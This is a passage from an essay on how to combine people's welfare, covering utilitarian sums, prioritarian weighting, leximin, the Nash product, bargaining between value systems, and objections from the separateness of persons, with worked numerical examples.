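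### When one person gets more out of everything

The equal split depends on people having the same utility function. If Ann instead gets twice as much utility as Bob from any amount, the total is highest when she receives more than he does, because that is where their marginal utilities are equal. How much more she receives depends on how quickly returns diminish.

| Bob's utility from y units | Ann's utility from x units | Condition for the highest total | Ann's share | Bob's share |
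|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 2x | None: each unit adds 2 with Ann and 1 with Bob | 100 | 0 |
| Square root of y | Twice the square root of x | x = 4y | 80 | 20 |
| Logarithm of y | Twice the logarithm of x | x = 2y | 67 | 33 |

With square roots, an equal split would give Ann twice Bob's utility. The split with the highest total gives her four times as much.

Edgeworth saw this and approved. He held that people with more capacity for pleasure should have more goods, and that this capacity rises with evolution. He used this to defend the privileges of birth, talent and the male sex on utilitarian grounds, and suggested extra votes for people with more capacity for happiness. He made an exception for famine, when he thought even people with unequal capacities should get about the same, because no refined pleasure can outweigh starvation. In the logarithmic example, sharing 10 units instead of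 100 narrows the absolute gap between Ann and Bob, but Ann still gets twice as much. Later economists mostly kept Edgeworth's mathematics and dropped the utilitarianism. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, argues that this made his tools acceptable but removed the core of his philosophical system.

Pigou answered the claim that the rich are better at enjoying money. He accepted that people who have long been poor adapt their tastes to poverty and may spend a windfall foolishly, but argued that if the higher income lasts, and especially if a new generation grows up with it, education and habit develop the capacity to enjoy it. On this view, redistribution removes the difference in enjoyment that was supposed to count against it. This seems a good reply about social classes, but it doesn't help someone whose disadvantage no income can remove.

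Sen based an objection on that in *On Economic Inequality* (1973). Suppose Bob has a disability and therefore gets half as much utility as Ann from any income. He would be worse off than Ann even with the same income, yet a utilitarian planner would give him less. Sen proposed instead that if one person is worse off than another at every level of income, a good rule must give that person more income.

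Whether the objection applies depends on how the disability lowers utility. If Bob needs a wheelchair that costs 20 units and is otherwise like Ann, maximising the sum gives him 60 and her 40, which leaves each with 40 to spend on everything else. If he needs two units to do what she does with one, he gets 33 with square roots and 50 with logarithms. If returns diminish faster still, as with minus one divided by the amount, he gets 59. So maximising the sum can favour a person who needs more goods to do the same things, provided returns diminish fast enough. It can't favour the disabled person in the case Sen described, where every unit adds less utility. Severe depression, which can dull almost every pleasure, might be like that.

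### Not knowing who gains more

In *The Economics of Control* (1944), the economist Abba Lerner argued that a planner who doesn't know whether Ann or Bob gets more from goods should divide income equally. Meade (1945), in *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, called Lerner's proof "interesting and elegant".

In the example with square-root utilities, an equal split gives a total of 21.2 whoever has the larger capacity. If the planner guesses that Ann does and gives her 80, the total is 22.4 if the guess is right and 17.9 if it is wrong. That is a gain of about 1.1 or a loss of about 3.3, so at even odds the guess lowers the expected total. Diminishing returns cause this asymmetry. With linear utilities, every split would give the same total on average, so the planner would have no reason to prefer one.

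According to *Generalized Probabilistic Egalitarianism* (2007), the most disputed part of Lerner's theorem is the assumption that every way of assigning utility functions to people is equally likely. If the planner is instead 75% sure that Ann has the larger capacity, the best split is about 66 to 34. A planner with any evidence about who gains more should therefore depart from equality, if only a little.

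Friedman's *Lerner on the Economics of Control* (1947) replaces the appeal to ignorance with the assumption that unequal incomes are statistically unrelated to people's capacity to enjoy them. Nobody knows each person's capacity, but if people were grouped by it, every group would have the same average income. Within a group everyone has the same utility function, so equalising incomes there raises total utility, and doing this in every group gives everyone in society the same income. The proof assumes that people care only about their own income, which Meade thought unrealistic, since a neighbour's diamond ring can cause envy. It also assumes that total income stays the same however it is divided. Lerner accepted that this is false, and that there would have to be a compromise between equality and incentives to produce.

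Friedman then turned the argument against Lerner. He imagined that someone had invented a way to measure capacity for enjoyment and found a hundred Americans who were such efficient "pleasure machines" that maximising satisfaction meant giving each of them ten thousand times the income of the next most efficient person. He asked whether Lerner would accept that. Friedman, who took this objection from Henry Simons, concluded that equality was the more fundamental aim and that Lerner's analysis discredited the aim of maximising satisfaction.

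The philosopher Robert Nozick made the same kind of case famous in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a utility monster, a being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. To maximise the total, everyone else would have to sacrifice themselves to it.

Diminishing returns partly limit the utility monster's share. If utilities are logarithmic, a monster that gets 1,000 times as much utility as anyone else from any amount of resources receives as much as 1,000 ordinary people, which is about 0.1% of everything in a society of a million. With square roots it receives as much as a million ordinary people, or half of everything, and with linear utilities it receives everything. The others still get something in the first two cases, but a large enough multiplier would make their shares as close to zero as we like.

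A common reply is that such a monster is too strange to be a fair test. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we can't really imagine a life millions of times more worth living than ours. This is a reason to distrust our intuitions about the monster, but it doesn't show that no such being could exist. *No Easy Eutopia*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could shape the future, suggests that more complex minds might have experiences far better than any human's. A society that could create them would face Nozick's problem in practice.

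### Half for certain or a chance of everything

Concave preferences also give people a reason to settle their conflicts. Suppose Ann and Bob have the same square-root utility function and are about to fight over the 100 units, each with an even chance of taking everything. Winning gives a utility of 10 and losing gives 0, so the fight has an expected utility of 5 for each of them. An even split gives each 7.07, and each would accept any certain share above 25 units rather than fight. With linear preferences, the split and the fight are equally good. If utility rose with the square of the amount, the split would give each 2,500 and the fight an expected 5,000, so both would rather fight.

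In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) extends this to groups with opposed values. In his example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if it means eliminating most habitats. Each side rates complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and each has an even chance of winning, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. But they could agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on, while keeping some of every species. Both sides might rate this compromise at about 60.

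We can plot every outcome on a graph, with one side's score on each axis. Gambles between the two total victories lie on a straight line. The best available deals lie on a frontier that bows outward from that line, because each side can secure what matters most to it and give up what it barely minds losing. Tomasik illustrates this with a formula in which the ecologists' score is 100 minus the square of the welfarists' score divided by 100. If the welfarists get 50, the ecologists get 75 instead of the 50 they would expect from fighting.

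Choosing a deal on the frontier requires a further rule. One rule, due to John Nash, is to choose the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over fighting. On Tomasik's curve, this gives the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63. Choosing the deal with the largest total score would give the welfarists 50, no more than they would expect from fighting, and the ecologists 75. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning, Nash's rule would give the welfarists about 34 and the ecologists about 88.

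Tomasik accepts that how well each side does depends on its power, and sees no way around this. This limits how much decency we can expect from compromise. The welfarists get 34 in the last case because they might have won. A group with no chance of winning would have nothing to bargain with, however badly off it was.

### Modest wants and unlimited ones

Some preferences are linear, meaning they don't have diminishing returns, and these can be very generous. For example, someone who wants to save as many lives as possible may think that saving ten villages is ten times as good as saving one, even though each villager has diminishing returns to food and shelter.

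A person with linear preferences can easily reach a deal with someone who wants little. Suppose Ann has no use for more than 5 of the 100 available units, while Bob values every unit equally. If each rates having all 100 units at 100, a winner-take-all fight with even odds is worth 50 to each of them. A deal that gives Ann 5 units and Bob 95 is worth 100 to her and 95 to him.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, applies this idea to the whole reachable universe. Suppose most people want a familiar kind of good world, with happiness, freedom and a healthy natural environment, while a smaller group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the smaller group could have every other galaxy. *No Easy Eutopia* puts the number of reachable galaxies at 20 billion, so the smaller group would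 give up only about one 20-billionth of the total.

A deal like this requires both sides to bargain. A planner who adds up utilities might treat Ann much worse. Suppose she has square-root utility and Bob gets 0.1 from every unit. The total is highest when Ann has 25 units and Bob has the rest, because beyond 25, another unit would add less than 0.1 to her utility. If the stock grows from 100 units to 1,000, Ann still gets 25 and Bob gets 975. If Bob gets 0.5 from each unit, Ann's share falls to a single unit. Whether she has enough therefore depends on how we compare her utility with Bob's, which Harsanyi's theorem leaves open.

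Two groups that both have linear preferences usually have less to offer each other, even if neither makes threats. If one wants only paperclips and the other only staples, Tomasik notes, dividing the resources is worth no more to either than a gamble for all of them at matching odds. Forethought adds that similar values can make this worse. People who worship different gods may both want all the temples, whereas either group could trade with environmentalists. Two groups with linear preferences may still gain from compromise if one needs planets for their metals and the other needs stars for their energy, or if people who value bliss and people who value wisdom agree to create beings who have both.

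Linear preferences also make people willing to take enormous risks. Forethought compares a guaranteed future in which a hundred billion people live good lives at any one time, all within our solar system, with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a nearly ideal future across the universe and otherwise ends in extinction. Someone whose preferences are linear in resources would choose the gamble, because the universe is so much bigger than the solar system.

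### Would great wealth make preferences linear?

One simple argument that combining preferences would produce humane values is that as people get richer, they spend a larger share on whichever want has the most slowly diminishing returns. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of what they spend on themselves plus 0.01 for every unit they spend on a cause. They do best to spend their first 2,500 units on themselves and the rest on the cause. With a million units, 99.75% goes to the cause.

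Forethought accepts much of this argument but points out that the cause could be anything, including helping strangers, thousands more years of one's own life, shrines to oneself, or a collection of galaxies. Some people may want more than a rival has, and two rivals who both want this can't both succeed. Pigou quotes the Italian writer Rignano's point that such contests are wasteful, because someone who wants to appear worth twice as much as a neighbour is just as satisfied with ten things when the neighbour has five as with a hundred when the neighbour has fifty. In principle both could cut back together and lose nothing, but neither has a reason to do it alone.

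Forethought estimates that today's billionaires have a combined wealth of about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. The essay treats this as weak evidence that much greater wealth would not make people much more altruistic. That seems fair, but we can learn little from it about whether billionaires' preferences are linear. A billionaire who reinvests the other 94% might be planning to give it away later, might want ever more control of companies, or might have run out of things to buy.

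Very rich people may also act as if their preferences were linear when they aren't, because any smooth concave curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Someone with a million dollars and square-root utility gains about 0.025 units of utility from a guaranteed $50 and almost exactly the same, on average, from a 50% chance of $100. But the same person would refuse to stake the whole million on a coin toss for two million. Near-linear choices over small sums therefore don't show that someone would gamble with a fortune, let alone with a society.

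It seems likely that extreme wealth would bring out some linear preferences, but not that everyone would have them or that they would be kind. Many people may want only a long, comfortable life among people they love. But in a very rich society, a plain sum would give even a few people with unlimited wants nearly all of any further growth.

The timing of a bargain could also matter. Forethought considers people who have some pressing wants but would also like unlimited amounts of something else. If they bargain while they are still fairly poor, meeting the pressing wants gives them most of what they care about. If they bargain once they are rich enough to have met those wants, they have only the unlimited want left to bargain over.

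## Rules that give extra weight to people who are badly off

When goods do less for people who already have plenty, a sum of utilities takes that into account. A rule for combining people's welfare can also give less weight to gains in welfare itself when the person is better off. For example, it can count the same ten-point gain in welfare as less important for a person at 70 than for a person at 1. Facts about the two people don't determine how much less important it is, so whoever designs the rule has to make a moral judgement.

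Rules that give extra weight to people who are badly off are called prioritarian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines prioritarianism as ranking outcomes by the sum g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ), where each w is one person's lifetime welfare and g is an increasing, concave function such as the square root. Utilitarianism uses the same sum without g. Adler and Norheim's *Prioritarianism in Practice* describes utilitarianism's influence on scholarship and government as sweeping.

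Derek Parfit drew philosophers' attention to prioritarianism in a 1991 lecture, starting from a case of Thomas Nagel's. Nagel has to choose where to live with two children, one healthy and one with a serious health condition. The sick child could get treatment in the city, but the healthy child would do better in the suburb. Parfit put the healthy child's well-being at 20 and the sick child's at 10 in the city, and at 25 and 9 in the suburb, so the suburb has the higher total, 34 to 30. Nagel thought that moving to the city would be an egalitarian decision, but Parfit offered a different reason for it, that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This reason doesn't depend on how people compare with each other, just as people high on a mountain would find it hard to breathe even if nobody lived lower down. Prioritarians can therefore avoid an awkward consequence of valuing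 equality for its own sake, that a disaster would be good in one way if it ruined the well-off and helped nobody.

Matthew Adler argues for giving extra weight to people who are badly off by appealing to competing claims. Suppose Iris is better off than Juan, and a transfer would reduce Iris's welfare by exactly as much as it would raise Juan's. If how well off people are affects the strength of their claims at all, Juan's claim is stronger.

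With Parfit's numbers, a little extra weight may not be enough. The sick child gains one point from the city and the healthy child loses five, so each of the sick child's points has to count more than five times as much for the city to come out ahead. Adding the square roots of the children's welfare levels still puts the suburb ahead, by 8.00 to 7.63. Adding −1/w for each child, where w is the child's welfare level, puts the city ahead, but only by −0.150 to −0.151.

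The rule's concavity adds to any concavity in people's own utility. In an earlier example, Ann and Bob shared 100 units of goods, both had square-root utility, and Ann got twice as much utility from any amount as Bob did. A plain sum gave Ann 80 units. If we treat their utilities as welfare and add the square roots of those utilities, Ann gets 61. Adding logarithms gives each of them 50, and adding negative reciprocals gives Ann 39 and Bob 61. Unlike plain addition, a sufficiently concave rule can therefore meet Sen's objection about a person whose disability halves the benefit they get from any income.

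Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism is really a separate view. If we define a person's "welfare" as the square root of their level, a prioritarian who adds square roots becomes a utilitarian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a measure of welfare has to be plausible in its own right, not chosen to produce the ranking we want. Under this definition, moving from level 0 to level 1 would improve a life exactly as much as moving from level 64 to level 81, and we can ask whether that is true of any actual lives.

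### How much extra weight?

In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a family of functions for measuring income inequality, and prioritarians can apply the same functions to welfare. They have the form

g(w) = w^(1−α) / (1−α),

with the natural logarithm of w taking over when α = 1. The number α expresses aversion to inequality. A small gain counts 2^α times as much for someone at 35 as for someone at 70, so it counts the same when α is 0, twice as much when α is 1 and four times as much when α is 2. The family includes the plain sum, square roots, logarithms and negative reciprocals.

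As α rises without limit, the ranking approaches leximin. Leximin ranks one outcome above another if its worst-off person is better off than the worst-off person in the other. If those two people are equally well off, it compares the second worst-off, and so on. It refines maximin, which compares only the worst-off people.

In the ten-person case, one person falls from 70 to 1 so that nine can rise from 70 to 80. For each rule, the second-to-last column below gives the level at which ten equal lives would be as good as Sacrifice. The last column gives the smallest number of gainers at which the rule permits the sacrifice.

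| α | What the rule adds up | Sacrifice is as good as everyone at | Gainers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Levels | 72.1 | 7 |
| 0.5 | Square roots | 66.4 | 13 |
| 1 | Logarithms | 51.6 | 32 |
| 2 | Negative reciprocals | 9.0 | 553 |
| 3 | Negative reciprocals of squares | 3.2 | 20,903 |
| No limit | Nothing (leximin) | About 1 | No number is enough |

Concavity increases the gains needed to justify sacrificing someone, but it doesn't rule out the sacrifice. With negative reciprocals, gains to a village wouldn't outweigh the tenth person's loss, but gains to a small town would. As with the plain sum, each gain can be tiny if enough people receive one. If a million people gain, 0.0003 points each is enough to justify the sacrifice with logarithms, and 0.005 is enough with negative reciprocals. Many philosophers deny that such small gains could ever outweigh a ruined life, however many people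 receive them.

Leximin forbids the sacrifice, but it also forbids many choices that seem harmless. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Darsh and a group of other people have a serious chronic illness, and Darsh also gets tension headaches. A pill can either cure everyone else of the illness or stop Darsh's headaches from getting slightly worse. Leximin requires giving the pill to Darsh, even if it could cure thousands of others.

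A rule can also give absolute priority only to people below a threshold and use an ordinary concave function above it. With a threshold of 20, this rule rejects Sacrifice however many people gain. It resembles the guaranteed floor that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's student groups chose. But it would also forbid letting one person fall from 20 to 19.9 so that a million people could rise from 21 to 80.

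The protection also depends on where zero is on the scale. Logarithms and negative reciprocals both fall without limit as a level approaches 0, so if the tenth person fell to exactly 0, neither rule would allow the sacrifice, however many people gained. If we added 100 to every level, so that misery was near 100 and a splendid life near 200, the logarithmic rule would allow the sacrifice with only 10 gainers. A plain sum doesn't have this problem, because adding 100 to everyone's level changes both totals equally. Anyone who uses Atkinson's functions therefore needs a meaningful zero point, such as a life no better than never having lived, and people may disagree about where that is.

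It is also not obvious which kind of inequality is worst. Wei (2026), in *Measure of Morality*, compares a group of four people with welfare levels of 10, 10, 10 and 1 to a group with levels of 10, 1, 1 and 1. The second group is further from equality in that a larger share of its welfare would have to be redistributed to make everyone equal. But Wei finds something especially bad about the first, in which one person bears all the disadvantage while the others live well, as in Sacrifice. Atkinson's measure of inequality is the proportion of total welfare that a group could give up and still be in an equally good state according to the rule, if it shared the rest equally. When α is 2, this is about 60% for both groups. Below 2 the second group counts as more unequal, and above 2 the first does. So people who object most to singling out a victim have a reason to choose a high α.

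### Gambles that everyone wants

McCarthy defends the idea that benefits to the worse off matter more, but thinks prioritarianism fails as a theory and notes that early discussions of it mostly left out risk. Risk causes serious trouble for prioritarianism. Suppose a coin toss would put either Ann or Bob at 100 and the other at 0, and the alternative is 40 for both. If each wants the highest expected level, both prefer the toss, which gives each an expected level of 50. But a rule that adds up the square roots of people's final levels favors the alternative, because the total is 10 whichever way the coin lands and 12.6 if both are at 40.

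The planner could instead apply the rule to people's prospects. Economists call this judging ex ante, or before the uncertainty is resolved, and they call judging by results ex post. Mongin and Pivato (2018) use this distinction to organise the subject. Ann and Bob each have an expected level of 50 from the toss, and the square roots of those add up to 14.1, which is more than 12.6, so the planner now agrees with Ann and Bob. But the planner also knows in advance that, however the coin lands, the same square-root rule will rank the result below the option they turned down.

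Every rule that favours moving welfare from the better off to the worse off faces this choice between overruling unanimous preferences and choosing a gamble whose every result it ranks as worse. The plain sum avoids the choice only because it is indifferent to such transfers. The conflict depends on people accepting more risk than the rule allows. If Ann and Bob ranked gambles by the average square root of their own welfare level, they would both choose 40 for certain, so following the rule would not overrule them.

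*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond 1967) criticized Harsanyi's sum for ignoring how people's chances are distributed. Suppose Ann and Bob need a kidney equally badly and there is only one. It would be equally good for either of them to get it, so if society's preferences follow expected utility theory, tossing a coin is as good as giving the kidney to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. A prioritarian who looks only at results also ranks the two options equally, since either way one person ends up with a kidney and one without. But a prioritarian who looks at each person's prospects can prefer the toss. If having the kidney means a level of 100 and not having it means 0, the square roots of the expected levels add up to 14.1 for the toss and 10 for giving it to Ann.

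Broome replied that fairness can be part of the outcome. Losing a fair draw is different from never having had a chance, so we can describe the two results differently and keep Harsanyi's premises. This seems right, but someone then has to decide how much a fair draw is worth. Looking at prospects instead raises the problem that, once the coin has landed in Ann's favour, a planner who reconsiders the prospects faces the original choice again and would rather toss a second time. To avoid tossing forever, the planner has to remember that Bob already had a chance.

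The tenth person also loses protection when a rule is applied to people's prospects instead of their results. Suppose the ten people draw lots to decide who will live at level 1 under Sacrifice. Before the draw, everyone has an expected level of 72.1, compared with 70 under Equal. A rule that applies a concave function to these expected levels accepts the draw, however large α is, and so does leximin. A rule that applies square roots to the final levels still rejects it. One person ends up in misery so that the other nine can go from 70 to 80, though some people may think that a fair draw treats everyone decently, as they might think of a wartime draft lottery.

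Judging by results is therefore safer for the worst-off, but it can seem intrusive when only one person is involved. In an example from Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve, Anandi is equally likely to develop a severe or a slight impairment and has to choose a treatment before finding out which.

| | If the impairment is severe | If it is slight | Average level | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
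| Treatment for the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.32 |
| Treatment for the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2.29 |

The treatment for the slight impairment gives Anandi a higher expected level, but the other treatment ranks higher under the square-root rule. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that the rule treats two possible futures of one person as if they were two people with competing claims.

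Some prioritarians reply that their view applies only to conflicts between people. Others accept the result because they think helping Anandi is more urgent in the future where she is worse off. A different rule takes each possible outcome, finds the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then averages those levels. This rule respects Anandi's choice but still overrides Ann and Bob's, since it values their coin toss at 25 each. It can also make a decision depend on the welfare of people the decision won't affect.

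### Multiplying instead of adding

Adding logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying levels, so the row for α = 1 also shows the results of Nash's rule (the Nash product) when the fallback is 0 for everyone instead of a fight. In the ten-person case, Equal's product is about 21 times Sacrifice's.

Using the product also avoids having to work out how one person's units compare with another's, a problem that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. If the tenth person doubles every number on their own scale, both products double, so Equal's product is still larger by the same factor.

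The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has argued that the option with the largest product of people's gains over the fallback can meet both utilitarian and egalitarian aims. The utilitarian aim is the highest average expected utility and the egalitarian aim is the highest minimum, and both require a common scale for comparing people's utilities. Garrabrant shows that if the group can randomise and everyone can gain something over the fallback, there is always a scale on which this option meets both aims.

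For example, suppose Ann's favourite plan is worth 10 to Ann and 0 to Bob, Bob's favourite is worth 0 to Ann and 30 to Bob, and a compromise is worth 8 to Ann and 18 to Bob. Bob's plan has the highest total, 30, compared with 26 for the compromise. The compromise has the highest product, 144. If we divide Ann's numbers by 8 and Bob's by 18, the compromise is worth 1 to each of them, for a total of 2. Ann's plan now totals 1.25 and Bob's 1.67, so the compromise has both the highest total and the highest minimum.

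This works in general because, close to 1, a small change in a number is almost the same as the change in its logarithm. If another option had a higher total on the new scale, giving it a tiny probability would raise the total and therefore the sum of the logarithms. That would also raise the product, which is impossible because the compromise already has the largest product. No option can give both people more than 1 either, because its total would be above the compromise's total of 2.

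The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because we had to know the winner before we could choose the scale. It is a good argument if we have no other way to compare Ann's gains with Bob's. But if we learn that Ann is choosing between holidays and Bob between treatments for severe pain, that looks like a strong reason to give Bob's preferences more weight, and the product can't reflect it.

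Garrabrant multiplies expected utilities, so this version of the product applies to prospects. It favours tossing a coin for the kidney and allows drawing lots for Sacrifice. Critics object that a group following it doesn't have rational preferences as expected utility theory defines them. Garrabrant accepts this and rejects the part of the theory that the rule violates, using the example of a couple deciding where to live.

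Suppose Atlanta is worth 6 to Ann and 2 to Bob, and Boston is worth 4 to Ann and 6 to Bob. The couple prefer Boston because the product of their utilities is 24 there and 12 in Atlanta. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of getting a job in California, which would be worth 4 to Ann and 20 to Bob. If Boston is their second choice, their expected utilities are 4 and 17.2, for a product of 68.8. If Atlanta is their second choice, their expected utilities are 4.4 and 16.4, for a product of 72.2. The chance of moving to California has made them prefer Atlanta to Boston if Bob doesn't get the job.

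Expected utility theory rules this out. Under its independence axiom, mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options can't reverse the preference between them. The reversal also seems to make the couple easy to exploit, because after settling on Atlanta they might pay to switch to Boston once they learn there is no job. Garrabrant replies that they would stick to the plan, because Bob has already had a good chance of something wonderful and it is fair to let Ann have Atlanta. A critic could say that Bob should compensate Ann in some other way that leaves them both better off. Garrabrant's case assumes that no efficient compensation is available, which seems plausible for a decision as big as where to live. The couple's behaviour doesn't look foolish, but it requires them to keep track of good outcomes that could have happened but didn't.

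The fallback point is a bigger problem for anyone hoping the product will give humane results. Suppose nine of the ten people are powerful enough to secure 65 each if negotiations fail, while the tenth would have 0. Under Equal, the nine gain 5 each over this fallback and the tenth gains 70. Under Sacrifice, the nine gain 15 each and the tenth gains 1. Tripling nine people's gains multiplies the product by 19,683, while cutting the tenth person's gain from 70 to 1 divides it by only 70. Sacrifice's product is therefore about 281 times as large, even though everyone fares the same under each option as before. The result switches from Equal to Sacrifice once the nine can secure about 53 each.

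A fairer fallback, such as 0 for everyone, would restore Equal. But somebody would have to impose it on nine people who could do better by walking away, so the tenth person's protection would come largely from the choice of fallback.

### Do people prefer the sum or the product?

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested which rule better matches people's intuitions. Adults in the United States, recruited through the online platform Mechanical Turk, were asked to imagine advising a local health department. Each participant saw three proposals affecting three equally large groups and chose the "best compromise". The proposals added years of life or reduced the cost of a medical visit, the days spent waiting for an appointment or the minutes spent travelling to one.

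In one scenario, one proposal saves one group $1 per visit and the other two groups $101 each, while a second proposal saves every group $51. The first proposal has the larger sum of savings (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

How often the rules disagree depends on the amounts used in the scenarios. When the researchers generated 19,657 scenarios using only the amounts 1, 51 and 101, the rules disagreed in 162 (0.8%). The rules disagreed in about 17% of scenarios when the amounts were drawn from the whole range between 1 and 101.

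The main experiment had 102 participants in each of four conditions. One group saw only the numbers. The other three groups also saw a bar chart in which the proposal with the largest sum covered the most area, a three-dimensional chart in which the proposal with the largest product filled the most volume, or both. Each condition produced 216 responses to scenarios where the rules disagreed and 132 to scenarios where they agreed. Random guessing would have matched each rule a third of the time.

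| What participants saw | Chose the product's proposal when the rules disagreed | Chose the sum's proposal when the rules disagreed | Chose the proposal both rules favoured when they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% | 42% |

Participants chose the product over the sum by a wide margin in every condition. The margin was widest with the area chart, even though that chart ought to have helped the sum. The results without charts are harder to interpret because those participants often failed to choose the proposal that ranked highest under both rules, perhaps because they found the numbers confusing. Moore and colleagues also report that participants preferred the product to Rawls's minimum, and to a sum with a penalty for inequality, when these rules and the product gave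 different results.

It is less clear that the participants were rejecting the sum of utilities, because the researchers added and multiplied dollars, days, minutes and years, not utilities. Someone who thinks that the first $51 off a medical bill helps more than the next $50 could choose the equal proposal and still be a utilitarian. If utility is the logarithm of the amount saved, the proposal with the largest product of savings also has the largest sum of utilities. The researchers varied what was at stake partly to check that the pattern wasn't limited to money, but people may see diminishing returns in shorter waits and longer lives too. The participants may therefore have been expressing a view about how much savings help people, about fairness, or both.

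Asking for the best compromise may also have favoured the product. People might answer differently if asked which proposal would do the most good, or which one they would vote for if they didn't know which group they belonged to.

Even so, the results fit the earlier finding that student groups rarely chose the highest average income without a floor. They suggest that many people want a rule between the plain sum and leximin. They don't show how many gainers those people would require before accepting a sacrifice, because the three groups were always the same size.

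## The objection that people are separate

Adding up benefits, even with extra weight for the worst-off, usually justifies a sacrifice if enough people gain. Rawls and Nozick objected to the adding itself. Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons", and Nozick made a similar complaint in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons. As an argument, it has four premises:

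1. A person can reasonably accept a loss now for a larger gain later, as people do at the dentist.
2. This is reasonable because the person who bears the loss also gets the gain, which compensates for it.
3. When a society sacrifices one person for many others, the person who bears the loss doesn't get the gain.
4. It is wrong to impose a serious loss on someone without compensation.

Adding gains and losses therefore makes sense within one life but not across several. In the ten-person case, Sacrifice gives nine people 90 extra points in total, but none of them gains more than 10, and the tenth person loses 69.

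The most common reply is that imposed losses don't always need compensation. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer point out that anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need already accepts uncompensated losses. In the ten-person case, if the ten already live under Sacrifice, moving to Equal takes 10 points from each of the nine and gives them nothing back, so a ban on uncompensated losses would keep the tenth person at level 1. Avoiding this result requires an account of what people are entitled to. Rawls starts from equality and Nozick from whatever people acquired fairly, and neither starting point comes from counting preferences.

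Harsanyi's followers can instead say that the tenth person did get something, because Sacrifice offered everyone a higher expected level than Equal before anyone knew who the victim would be. This is a fair point if the victim really was chosen by lot, but someone born into a despised caste never had a nine-in-ten chance of a splendid life.

Parfit questioned the second premise. He argued in *Reasons and Persons* that a life is held together by memory, character and other connections that come in degrees, so a sixty-year-old may have little in common with the teenager who started smoking. If so, their being the same person may matter less than the objection assumes. Parfit saw that this argument could also cast doubt on whether a benefit at one time in a person's life compensates for a burden at another.

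Rawls thought utilitarians were wrong to apply one person's way of choosing to a whole society. Harsanyi's theorem requires society to choose between gambles as a single rational individual would, so Rawls's diagnosis is close to right, even though the theorem doesn't state that society is one person.

### Do the numbers count?

In 1977 the philosopher John Taurek drew an extreme conclusion from the separateness of persons. He imagined having a drug that could save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who each need a fifth. Most people would save the five. Taurek said he would toss a coin, because none of the six would lose more than their own life.

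*Each Counts for One* (Muñoz 2024) corrects some common misreadings of Taurek, such as that he requires everyone to toss a coin or thinks every choice is permissible. On Taurek's view, you may save either the one person or the five, but you must save someone if doing so requires little sacrifice, and you may not save only one of the five when you could save all of them.

Parfit replied that we save the larger number because we give equal weight to saving each person. Taurek thought a policy of saving the larger number failed to show equal concern. Muñoz argues that equality favours neither view. Parfit's principle works like majority rule and Taurek's like a rule that gives everyone a veto, and under both, swapping two people's names doesn't change the result.

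Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon argued that an additional person should break a tie between two strangers who need rescuing. Suppose a rescuer would toss a coin to choose between them. If a third stranger joins the second and the rescuer still tosses the coin, the third person's life seems to have made no difference. Muñoz replies that one extra vote often makes no difference under a two-thirds majority rule either, and nobody thinks such a rule treats voters unequally.

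Another argument compares saving Al, saving Bob, and saving both Bob and Cait. Saving Bob and Cait is better than saving only Bob. If saving Bob is exactly as good as saving Al, then saving Bob and Cait must be better than saving Al. Taurek can deny that saving Bob is exactly as good as saving Al. Someone who can't decide between coffee and tea often still can't decide when the coffee comes with a dollar, which suggests that the two drinks weren't exactly equally good to them. Philosophers say that such options are on a par. If saving Al and saving Bob are on a par, saving Bob and Cait need not be better than saving Al.

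Muñoz still finds Taurek's view close to incredible, but suspects that no argument from neutral premises can refute it. Even if the view were true, it would do little to promote humane values, since it permits a rescuer to save one stranger and leave fifty to die.

### Jones and the football match

Scanlon's best-known case, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), involves very unequal harms. Equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has fallen on Jones's arm and is giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Otherwise he must wait an hour for the match to end. Most people think the station should help Jones at once, however many millions are watching.

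Scanlon's theory explains this by comparing complaints one at a time. Jones's complaint about an hour of agony is much stronger than any viewer's complaint about missing part of a match, and the viewers can't pool their complaints. The theory has more trouble explaining why numbers should matter. In *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, Zhang (2024) quotes Scanlon's later remark that the part of his book on aggregation seemed the least satisfactory to him.

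Parfit offered a prioritarian explanation, that helping Jones matters more because he is so much worse off than the viewers. But if his interests get only finite extra weight, the interests of a large enough audience would still outweigh them. Parfit also pointed out that comparing people one at a time gives bad results when the smaller benefits would go to people who are worse off. For example, it favours giving one adult fifty more years of life over giving a million children with cancer five more years each.

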